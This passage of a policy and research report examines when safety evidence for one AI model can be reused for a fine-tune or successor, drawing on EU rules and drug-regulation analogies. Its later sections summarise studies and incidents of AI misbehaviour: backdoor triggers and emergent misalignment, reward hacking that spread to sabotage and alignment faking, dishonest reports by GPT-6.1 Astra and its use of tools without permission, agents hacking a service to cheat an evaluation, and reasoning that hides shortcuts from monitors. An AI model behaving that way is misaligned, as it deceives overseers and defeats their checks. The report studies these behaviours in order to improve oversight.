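Several teams have tried to restore the safe behaviour a model loses in fine-tuning by transferring it from another model. This differs from a bridging study, which transfers evidence of safety rather than the behaviour itself. A developer that uses such a method has changed the model again and still has to show that the transfer worked.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, built a small set of additional weights that carries safety training and works across fine-tunes of the same base model. For each new fine-tune, a developer uses a few examples to adjust only how strongly the added weights apply in each layer. On average across five base models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers by 7.7 percentage points, and adding SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5. The reduction ranged from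 2.8 to 26 points depending on the model and task. With SafeGene, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to classify film reviews still gave harmful answers to 48 per cent of the prompts in one test set.

Another approach is to make safety harder to lose. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining as a teacher for an ordinary model. The ordinary model wrote its own responses to safety prompts, and the teacher's predictions corrected it word by word. When the researchers later fine-tuned this student on mathematics problems, its attack success rate rose by 5 points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety training. The method roughly halved the increase but did not eliminate it, so a student's later fine-tunes would still need testing.

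Han and Takahashi also designed a patch, which raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. For the Qwen group, some versions of the patch improved safety but reduced general ability or made the models refuse more harmless requests. A change that raises a model's safety score above A's may also have other effects, as may have happened with the new stabiliser that Johnson & Johnson introduced to make Eprex safer.

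### What a proof can certify

A guarantee that held for every possible fine-tune would make these tests unnecessary. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a limited one. Their method finds a region T around the original weights such that, for every set of weights θ in T,

E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ is a score where lower is better, such as the error rate on a stated task. E is the average score over inputs x with correct answers y, and δ is the highest acceptable average. In the simplest version, T gives each weight a permitted interval. Someone can then fine-tune the model on any data by any method, and the procedure moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest edge. The guarantee then covers the resulting model without a new test.

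It depends on several assumptions. The score must have fixed upper and lower limits, and the examples used to compute the region must be independent draws from the inputs that the guarantee is about. Because the examples are only a sample, the worst average the method finds on them has to be below δ by a safety allowance. For a score between 0 and 1, the allowance is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of error, it is 1.2 percentage points. The method therefore couldn't certify a failure rate below 1.2 per cent even if no permitted set of weights failed on any example. Certifying a rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 1.5 million examples.

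The method's bounds also get looser with each layer, and the permitted intervals for early layers can shrink until those weights can hardly move. In the language-model experiments, the team certified only a simple classifier that used a frozen language model's output to label text as hateful or not, or by sentiment. Nobody has yet certified the refusals of a model like A in this way. Such a proof would cover average behaviour on the stated kind of request, not on the kind an attacker would choose. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could also skip the step that moves them back into the permitted intervals.

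### Reusing parts of a safety case

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) take a less mathematical approach in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. They ask which parts of a safety case can stay fixed and which need new work when a developer retrains a component of a system such as a self-driving car.

Their process begins before anything has changed, when the developer lists the assumptions that would invalidate the safety case if they became false and builds monitors for them. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, would get a monitor that detects when the speaker isn't an adult. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to improve the model, people who know the safety case work out which parts of it are affected. Sometimes restricting how the system is used is enough. If not, the developer retrains as little of the model as possible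 and repeats only the relevant parts of the assurance work. For instance, the developer would have to justify the labels on new data, but not those on old data.

For the insurer's fine-tune, this would mean keeping the evidence about A's original training data and reviewing the letters. The retrained model itself is more difficult. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that has learned in stages. They suggest that work on "frozen" portions of the model may not need repeating, but the fine-tuning studies give reason to be careful. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves all the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. The models still became more harmful, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as it did before.

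### Where the law draws the line

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if A's developer trains A further, the result is legally still A, however much it changes, though for the most capable models the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout. If another company changes A, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose).

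The Commission uses computing power as an indicator of such a change. The threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A company that exceeds the threshold with such a model takes on the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances and that the guidelines are not legally binding. It will still base its enforcement on them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later.

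The insurer's fine-tune would fall far below the threshold. Meta pretrained Llama-3.2-1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. Even if Fraser and colleagues' examples averaged 300 tokens each, five passes through them would total about 22 million tokens, more than 100,000 times too few to meet the threshold. Yet this fine-tuning substantially weakened the model's refusals.

More computing power doesn't reliably mean more risk either. In most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, harm rose early and then declined as training continued, so later checkpoints were often safer. Han and Takahashi found that Llama-3.2-1B scored 17.5 points worse on safety before instruction training than the finished version did. Instruction training normally takes a small share of a model's total computing power, so if it can improve safety that much, it's unsurprising that a small amount of further training can undo some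 of the improvement.

The threshold makes more sense as a way to assign paperwork. A company can estimate in advance how much computing power a modification will use, while a threshold based on behaviour would require every small business to run safety tests to find out whether the law applied to it. Computing power is also a better guide to new capabilities than to changes in behaviour. But the Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that A's developer couldn't reasonably foresee how a modification above it would change systemic risk. That suggests the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which the results for public fine-tunes make doubtful. The evidence so far suggests that the amount of fine-tuning, one of the predictors that Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted to test, is a poor guide to changes in refusals.

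The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), signed in September 2025, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This wording is looser than a limit on computing power because "substantially" leaves room to consider how a model's behaviour has changed. But the duty applies to frontier developers, and an insurer that trained A a little further would probably not be one.

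Under either law, then, the insurer's fine-tuned model could lose many of A's refusals without anyone having to write a new report. The developer and the insurer would still have to test the model to find out whether A's safety case holds for it.

### Comparing the fine-tune with A

The steps below adapt ICH's comparability guideline for changed manufacturing processes to the insurer's model. They are a proposal, and nobody has tried them.

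The developer first goes through A's safety case and marks every claim that the new training could affect. The evidence about identity checks still applies. If A was unable to help with a particular harm even when it didn't refuse, weaker refusals hardly matter for that harm, and a short check that the fine-tuned model hasn't gained that ability may be enough. Claims that depend on A refusing need the most work.

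| Order | Test, run on both the fine-tune and A | Result that stops the developer relying on A's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary requests and the insurer's own tasks | Incoherent or one-word answers, which make the later safety scores meaningless |
| 2 | About 500 harmful requests on many subjects | A clear rise in harmful answers |
| 3 | Dangerous skills that A was already close to having | A score above the threshold of concern |
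| 4 | The separate filters, applied to each model's answers | More harmful answers getting through |
| 5 | The full non-inferiority test, with and without signs of a test | An upper bound outside the margin |

The harmful requests should go well beyond insurance, because narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated areas. Five hundred requests are enough to detect a large change. If A complies with 1 per cent of them and the fine-tune's true rate is 4 per cent, a test of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rise exceeds a margin of half a percentage point. The full test needs about 4,900 requests per model at that margin, so the developer should save it for fine-tunes that have passed the smaller tests.

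The tests should use the same prompts, settings and judges for both models, and people should read a sample of the answers, especially where the judges disagree. Every retrained version must be compared with A as originally assessed, not just with the previous version. Otherwise, if monthly retraining raised harmful compliance by half a percentage point each time, it could go from 1 to 7 per cent in a year without any comparison showing the full rise.

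If the fine-tune passes every test, the developer can add the results to A's safety case, in an addition that covers only the insurer's use. If the range of uncertainty crosses the margin, testing more prompts may give a clear result. If the fine-tune is clearly worse at refusing, the evidence about A's refusals no longer applies to it, but the rest of the case may still apply. The developer could, for example, add an output filter and test the fine-tune and filter together.

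The fine-tune needs a new safety case if the main argument depends on a claim that has failed and can't be replaced, or if the fine-tune has crossed a capability threshold. It also needs one if it causes a kind of harm that A never caused, because A's case has no argument about that harm and no margin to compare it with.

An insurer that had downloaded A's weights could run most of these tests itself. But it couldn't work out which claims were at risk, or which margins to use, unless the developer shared A's safety case.

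## Successor models and the rule of the safe reference

B shares no weights with A, so its developer can't present it as A with some extra training. A developer can still rely partly on one model's assessment for another under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

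### Appendix 2, clause by clause

Developers apply the rule to one risk at a time. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. B could count as similarly safe to A for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Each comparison is between one version of A and one version of B, so a developer can't compare B with combined results from several versions of A.

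To serve as a safe reference model, A must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. Otherwise it must have completed the full risk assessment, its developer must have judged the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
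3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

B is then "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

1. After a search for risks, the developer can't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which B would cause the harm.
2. B scores no higher than A, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of skills relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
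3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The scenario test can rule out a model regardless of its scores. For example, if A could help only novices and B could also help experts, helping experts would be a new scenario.

The benchmark test needs some tolerance. If a developer tested an identical copy of A on ten independent benchmarks, the copy would score higher on about half of them by chance. The probability that it would score no higher on any of the ten is about 1 in 1,000. But a tolerance based on statistical noise gives developers a reason to use small benchmarks. On a benchmark with 200 questions, scores of 60 per cent for A and 66 per cent for B would fall within the tolerance, though the true gap could be almost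 14 points.

The Code deals with this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement errors and missing information about the reference model, but it doesn't specify how wide. A cautious developer could require B to pass a non-inferiority test, which would need more than 200 questions.

If A loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or to complete all the work it skipped for B. That is a long time for a product that may last little more than a year. But the developer's other duties continue in the meantime, and it may have to restrict or withdraw B if it finds that B's own risks are unacceptable.

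### What the developer gains

The main benefit is that the developer doesn't need independent external evaluators to test B for the risk in question. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to B after release to study that risk, or publish a summary of B's safety report. If B is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update of the report.

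The developer must still run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a full report that justifies the claim of similar safety. So unlike a bridging study, which reduces the number of trials, the rule mostly reduces outside scrutiny. A developer that searches for a qualified external evaluator and can't find one may also go ahead without one, but it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code attaches no such condition to the exemption for similarly safe models, apart from the safety margin in the comparison.

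ICH's E5 guideline on foreign drug data asks similar questions but allows a wider range of answers.

| Question | E5 | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old evidence good enough? | The foreign data must meet the regulator's own standards | A full assessment and a report, or release before July 2025 |
| Is an important difference likely? | The drug's sensitivity, medical practice, and experience with related drugs | No new scenario that the developer can reasonably foresee |
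| What new data are needed? | Anything from none to full clinical trials | Benchmarks of capability, besides the developer's usual evaluations |
| Who decides? | The regulator | The developer, which explains its decision to the AI Office |

E5 and Appendix 2 also treat ignorance differently. Under E5, an unfamiliar class of drug is a reason to ask for a clinical trial. Appendix 2 counts only differences that the developer knows of or could reasonably foresee, so a difference that nobody has noticed doesn't prevent the finding. The Code limits this problem by requiring developers to evaluate propensities as well as capabilities. But the finding removes the duty to use external evaluators, who are the most likely to notice what a developer has missed.

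### Why a stronger successor gains little

The benchmark test excludes most successors, because companies usually release a new model to outperform the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and the first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. On the Sandbox Bench test, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. No earlier OpenAI model could plausibly be Astra's safe reference for cyberattacks.

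Under Appendix 2, a successor that is slightly too capable loses the whole exemption for that risk, with no intermediate option. E5, by contrast, may require only a small pharmacological study or one clinical trial for a sensitive drug. The Code separately lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but only if they were of the same model.

Cheaper models are better candidates. GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost relative of Astra, performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in many areas. OpenAI's results on four difficult biology tests show how hard it can be to tell whether one model scores "no higher" than another.

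| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus shells (higher is better) | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Function of the protein SHP2 (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells (higher is better) | 0.43 | 0.463 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of phages and plasmids (lower is better) | 11.35 | 12.9 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

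GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the tests and worse on the other two. A developer would have to argue that the two improvements were minor, which would be reasonable because both models were far from the thresholds.

The result can also depend on how much computing each model uses. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 30.3 per cent and GPT-6 Sol 22.1 per cent. But GPT-5.6 Sol produced far more output, and GPT-6 Sol did better when both produced similar amounts. GPT-6 Sol is therefore more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol for an attacker with a small computing budget, but less capable for one with a large budget. A developer should compare the two at several budgets before claiming that either is no more capable than the other.

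### When developers reassess a model

Large developers have their own rules for deciding when a new model needs a full assessment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release and major changes in how it deploys existing ones. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. OpenAI says frequent releases require evaluations that can keep pace. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the plan as automated tests that need few resources, supplemented less often by rigorous "Deep Dives".

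OpenAI later published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European Code and California's law. The document applies the company's risk process to covered models released externally and, in some cases, to those used only internally. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, relies on periodic Risk Reports instead. Version 3.0, which introduced them, committed Anthropic to publishing one every three to six months. If Anthropic released a significantly more capable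 model in between, it would explain how that model changed the analysis. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that version 3.0 required an independent review only if a model met the very high bar of being "highly capable" and Anthropic judged the report to be significantly redacted.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

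All three companies thus rely mainly on increases in capability to trigger a new assessment. That makes sense for risks that grow with capability, but a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. OpenAI has partly filled this gap by requiring its Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. None of these policies gives a general rule for how much of the old assessment still applies once a new one is due.

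### Three models that relied on another's results

OpenAI did not run its Critical-level biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family. It skipped them because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every biology test for the lower level, called High. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored below the Critical threshold on all four Critical-level tests.

This argument assumes that a model weaker on the easier tests will also be weaker on the harder ones. The table above gives some reason to doubt this, because GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than the generally stronger Astra on two of the four tests. Those gaps were tiny, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol was well short of every threshold. Luna would have had to beat it by a wide margin to change the conclusion, so the shortcut was probably safe. It would have been much riskier if GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.595 against a threshold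 of 0.600.

A more general weakness is that each model's score may be only a lower bound on its capabilities. AI Lab Watch reports that OpenAI itself regards a single attempt at measurement this way, since better prompting or tools may reveal more. Two lower bounds don't show which model is more capable. If testers got 90 per cent of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do but only 70 per cent of what Luna could do, Luna could score lower and still be the stronger model.

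The same reasoning would not have worked for Luna's propensities. Luna was the weaker of the two cheaper GPT-6 models at most cyber tasks, but it refused 87.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol did better on biology jailbreaks. OpenAI rightly tested Luna's refusals and alignment separately. It left Luna out of tests of how well models can control their written reasoning, citing past practice, which is a weaker justification than a result from a stronger model.

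OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) transferred evidence in the opposite direction, from a less capable product to a more capable one. The company generally treated results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights but does more parallel computing before it answers. It tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could materially affect a risk or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi considered this fine in most cases but had some suspicions.

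Identical weights are a good reason to expect similar habits, but not similar capabilities. A model that solves a dangerous problem in 5 per cent of attempts will succeed 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶) if it makes 16 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer. OpenAI's exception is therefore essential, and it should cover any dangerous skill for which extra attempts help.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, it relied on the earlier model. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable", so it didn't need a full assessment. Anthropic ran a selection of safety tests anyway, which was sensible because computing and training time are poor guides to changes in behaviour.

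Developers also reuse descriptions of safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the approach to safety for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as for its two predecessors. But a new model can belong in a higher risk category even when the approach is similar. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes an approach similar to that for earlier Instant models, though GPT‑5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity and biology.

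### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, news came that the company had dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

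Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that the new version was more capable than its predecessor but worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Less than four weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had been praised for, among other things, staying within scope.

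The version number of GPT-6.1 Astra did not indicate how the model would behave. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra despite the small change in the number. After the bigger step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, the newer model behaved better in a test where OpenAI set tasks that needed a search tool and then disabled the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to tell the user in 77.8 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6 per cent. OpenAI estimated that misaligned behaviour rose slightly between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, another small step, though nearly all of it was minor.

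Appendix 2 would not have let GPT-6.1 Astra use GPT-6 Astra as its reference, because the new model was more capable. But the same decline in honesty could occur in a model that was no more capable, and the benchmark test would not detect it. That model would fail only under the clause on known differences, and only if someone had tested it for deception. OpenAI's staff found the problem in this case, and the Code doesn't exempt developers from internal testing. But a developer might miss a subtler decline, leaving external evaluators to find it.

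### How small differences add up

Generic drugs avoid drift because every company must compare its product with the original. Trials of new drugs often compare them with the current standard treatment, which can change over time. Companies commonly set the non-inferiority margin so that a new drug must keep at least half of the old one's benefit. If a drug cuts the death rate in a disease from 20 to 10 per cent, a successor exactly at that limit would have a death rate of 15 per cent. If the next two drugs each kept only half the benefit of the one before, their rates would be 17.5 and 18.75 per cent, and the last would be hardly better than no treatment.

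In practice, a chain that bad is very unlikely. A drug exactly at the limit has only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the usual test, so three in a row would all pass about once in 64,000 tries. In simulations of such chains in 2010, serious drift was rare except when the older drug's effect had changed since its own trial. An antibiotic, for instance, becomes easier to match once bacteria develop resistance to it.

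Similarly, AI safeguards can weaken as attackers learn. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of jailbreaks that asked for high-risk biological help, while GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8 per cent. OpenAI designed these attacks to defeat earlier models and ran the tests without the filters in its products, so the lower figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But on those attacks, a new model could be much worse than GPT-6 Sol and still look safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also change the reference by updating it, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

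American medical device rules show what can happen when regulators allow chains of comparison. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA may have cleared that older device by comparison with a still older one. Devices already on sale when the law changed in May 1976 could start a chain, even though the FDA had never reviewed them.

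DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moved against metal, reached American patients by this route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. Researchers later traced its regulatory ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those devices were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using.

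The long ancestry doesn't prove that drift caused the failures, since a single comparison with an unsuitable older hip could have led to the same failures. But the harm was common enough for a trial to detect. At a rate of 13 per cent, 300 patients followed for five years would have about 39 repeat operations.

Capability could grow substantially over a chain of AI models even if each increase looks minor. The table uses the earlier example of a dangerous task with ten steps, all of which a model must get right. Each model in the table is 2 percentage points better at each step than the one before.

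| Model | Success rate on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 80% | 11% |
| First successor | 82% | 14% |
| Second successor | 84% | 17% |
| Third successor | 86% | 22% |
| Fourth successor | 88% | 28% |
| Fifth successor | 90% | 35% |

A developer might reasonably disregard any one of these increases, but the fifth successor is more than three times as likely to complete the task as the original reference. A direct comparison between the two would have shown this.

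### Whether Appendix 2 prevents such chains

Appendix 2 doesn't require that external evaluators have tested the reference model, or that a developer compare each new model with the first in the series. Whether a similarly safe model can become the next reference depends on how one reads the condition that a reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process".

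The clause on lost status refers to parts of the full process that a similarly safe model was exempt from. This suggests that such a model has not completed the full process and so could not be a reference for another model. This reading also fits the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer could still argue that a similarly safe model has completed every part of the process that applied to it. A could then be the reference for a second model, the second for a third, and so on, with no external evaluation after A. The AI Office could settle the question by confirming the stricter reading.

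Even on the looser reading, the Code has a protection that the 510(k) process lacks. Developers must check each model against fixed risk tiers, defined mainly by capability, and may release it only if the risk is acceptable in itself. A chain of models could therefore drift towards the edge of a tier, but it shouldn't cross that edge unnoticed if the developer's own evaluations are sound. But after several links, the current model may be unlike any that people outside the company have tested.

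The allowance for models released before July 2025 resembles the American one for devices sold before 1976. These models can be references without having gone through the Code's assessment, although the other two conditions still apply. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of leading models at the time. The allowance is of little use for today's strongest models, which score far higher than any of these. It matters more for small, cheap models that only match the leaders of 2025. Their developers could rely on an old model whose safeguards nobody has tested against the attacks of 2026, unless the developers already had reason to think that the old model's risks had become unacceptable.

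Developers can prevent most of this drift without waiting for a change in the Code. They could run each new model and the last model in the series that external evaluators tested on the same current tests. Each report could then name the older model and give the total difference between the two, as well as the new model's difference from the previous release.

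## Models trained towards different objectives

Model C could pass the benchmark test in Appendix 2, because it may be no more capable than A. But C's training rewarded finishing long tasks without help, while A's rewarded answers that people rated highly. If C developed different habits as a result, A's results on honesty and refusals could be wrong for C.

### Three meanings of "objective"

A model's objective can mean its stated purpose, its training reward or its acquired goals. The stated purpose is what the developer says the model is for. The training reward is the score that training raises. Acquired goals are the results that the model's behaviour tends to produce across many situations, including some that training never covered. This definition doesn't require the model to want anything.

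A developer that starts selling A as a coding agent changes only the stated purpose. The weights stay the same, so this resembles giving a drug to new patients. C differs from A in its reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights θ to raise

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where x is a training task, y is the model's response, R is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and responses. Suppose one version of C finishes its tasks properly, and another only makes the grader record success. If the grader can't tell them apart, both earn the same J, though they could behave very differently after release.

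Models with the same final training can end up with different goals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. A developer who looks up C's reward therefore still has to test for C's goals.

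### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended violence or the enslavement of humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

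The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent reason for the code mattered more than the code itself. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. Testers who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost no misalignment, much as a trial in Japan could have missed carbamazepine's skin reactions.

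A refusal test would have missed most of the problem too. The insecure-code model complied with about 4 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests. The team also trained a version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. That version complied with about 65 per cent of the same set but gave hardly any misaligned answers to the open questions.

Other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rate of misaligned answers varies a lot. Betley and colleagues themselves found a rate of only about 5 per cent in an open-weight Qwen model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reached 40 per cent by training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The effect can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI researchers needed only about 120 examples of secure code to bring a misaligned GPT-4o's rate back to zero on their test.

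Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning damages a model's alignment broadly but unevenly across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer might use this to choose which questions to test first.

### When a model learns to cheat

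A careful developer would keep insecure code like Betley's out of its training data. C's data may contain no such bad behaviour, but C could still learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make the tests report success instead of fixing the program. The longer a task is, the harder it is for a grader to check how the model finished it.

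In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. They had taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. When they asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

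The team then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned in tasks where it used tools. If C had the same fault, it would pass a bridging study that repeated only A's chat tests.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost every time. As in the security-class version of Betley's experiment, the reason given for a behaviour changed what else the model learned from it. A developer comparing C with A therefore needs to know what instructions went with each reward. The researchers had taught this model how to cheat, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training has the same result.

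Training a model to cheat in minor ways can make it cheat in more harmful ones. In the post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made the cheating more likely to generalise. Still, a developer that sees C cheat on trivial tasks has reason to test whether it also cheats when the harm would be serious.

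Reward hacking has also caused harm outside the laboratory. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) recounts that in July hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention it. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, and the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open questions.

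The mathematics behind this is fairly simple if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher had before it acquired the trait. Suppose that the trait comes from a small change Δₜ to those weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own change is approximately

Δₛ = η × E[JᵀJ] × Δₜ

where η is the size of the step and J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Multiplying both sides by Δₜ gives

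Δₜ · Δₛ = η × E[|JΔₜ|²] ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, sideways, whatever the training data are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, and in the experiments traits generally didn't pass between such models.

Researchers disagree about how widely the effect applies. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a Qwen model. Another team found it in a Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Fraser and colleagues used. But the paper focuses on open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes the GPT models.

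If C's developer used another version of the same base model to generate training data, checking the data for bad content may not be enough. The safety case should identify the model that generated the data and include that model's test results.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. The penalty was still meant to prevent shortcuts, but the model could now also avoid it by leaving them out of its reasoning.

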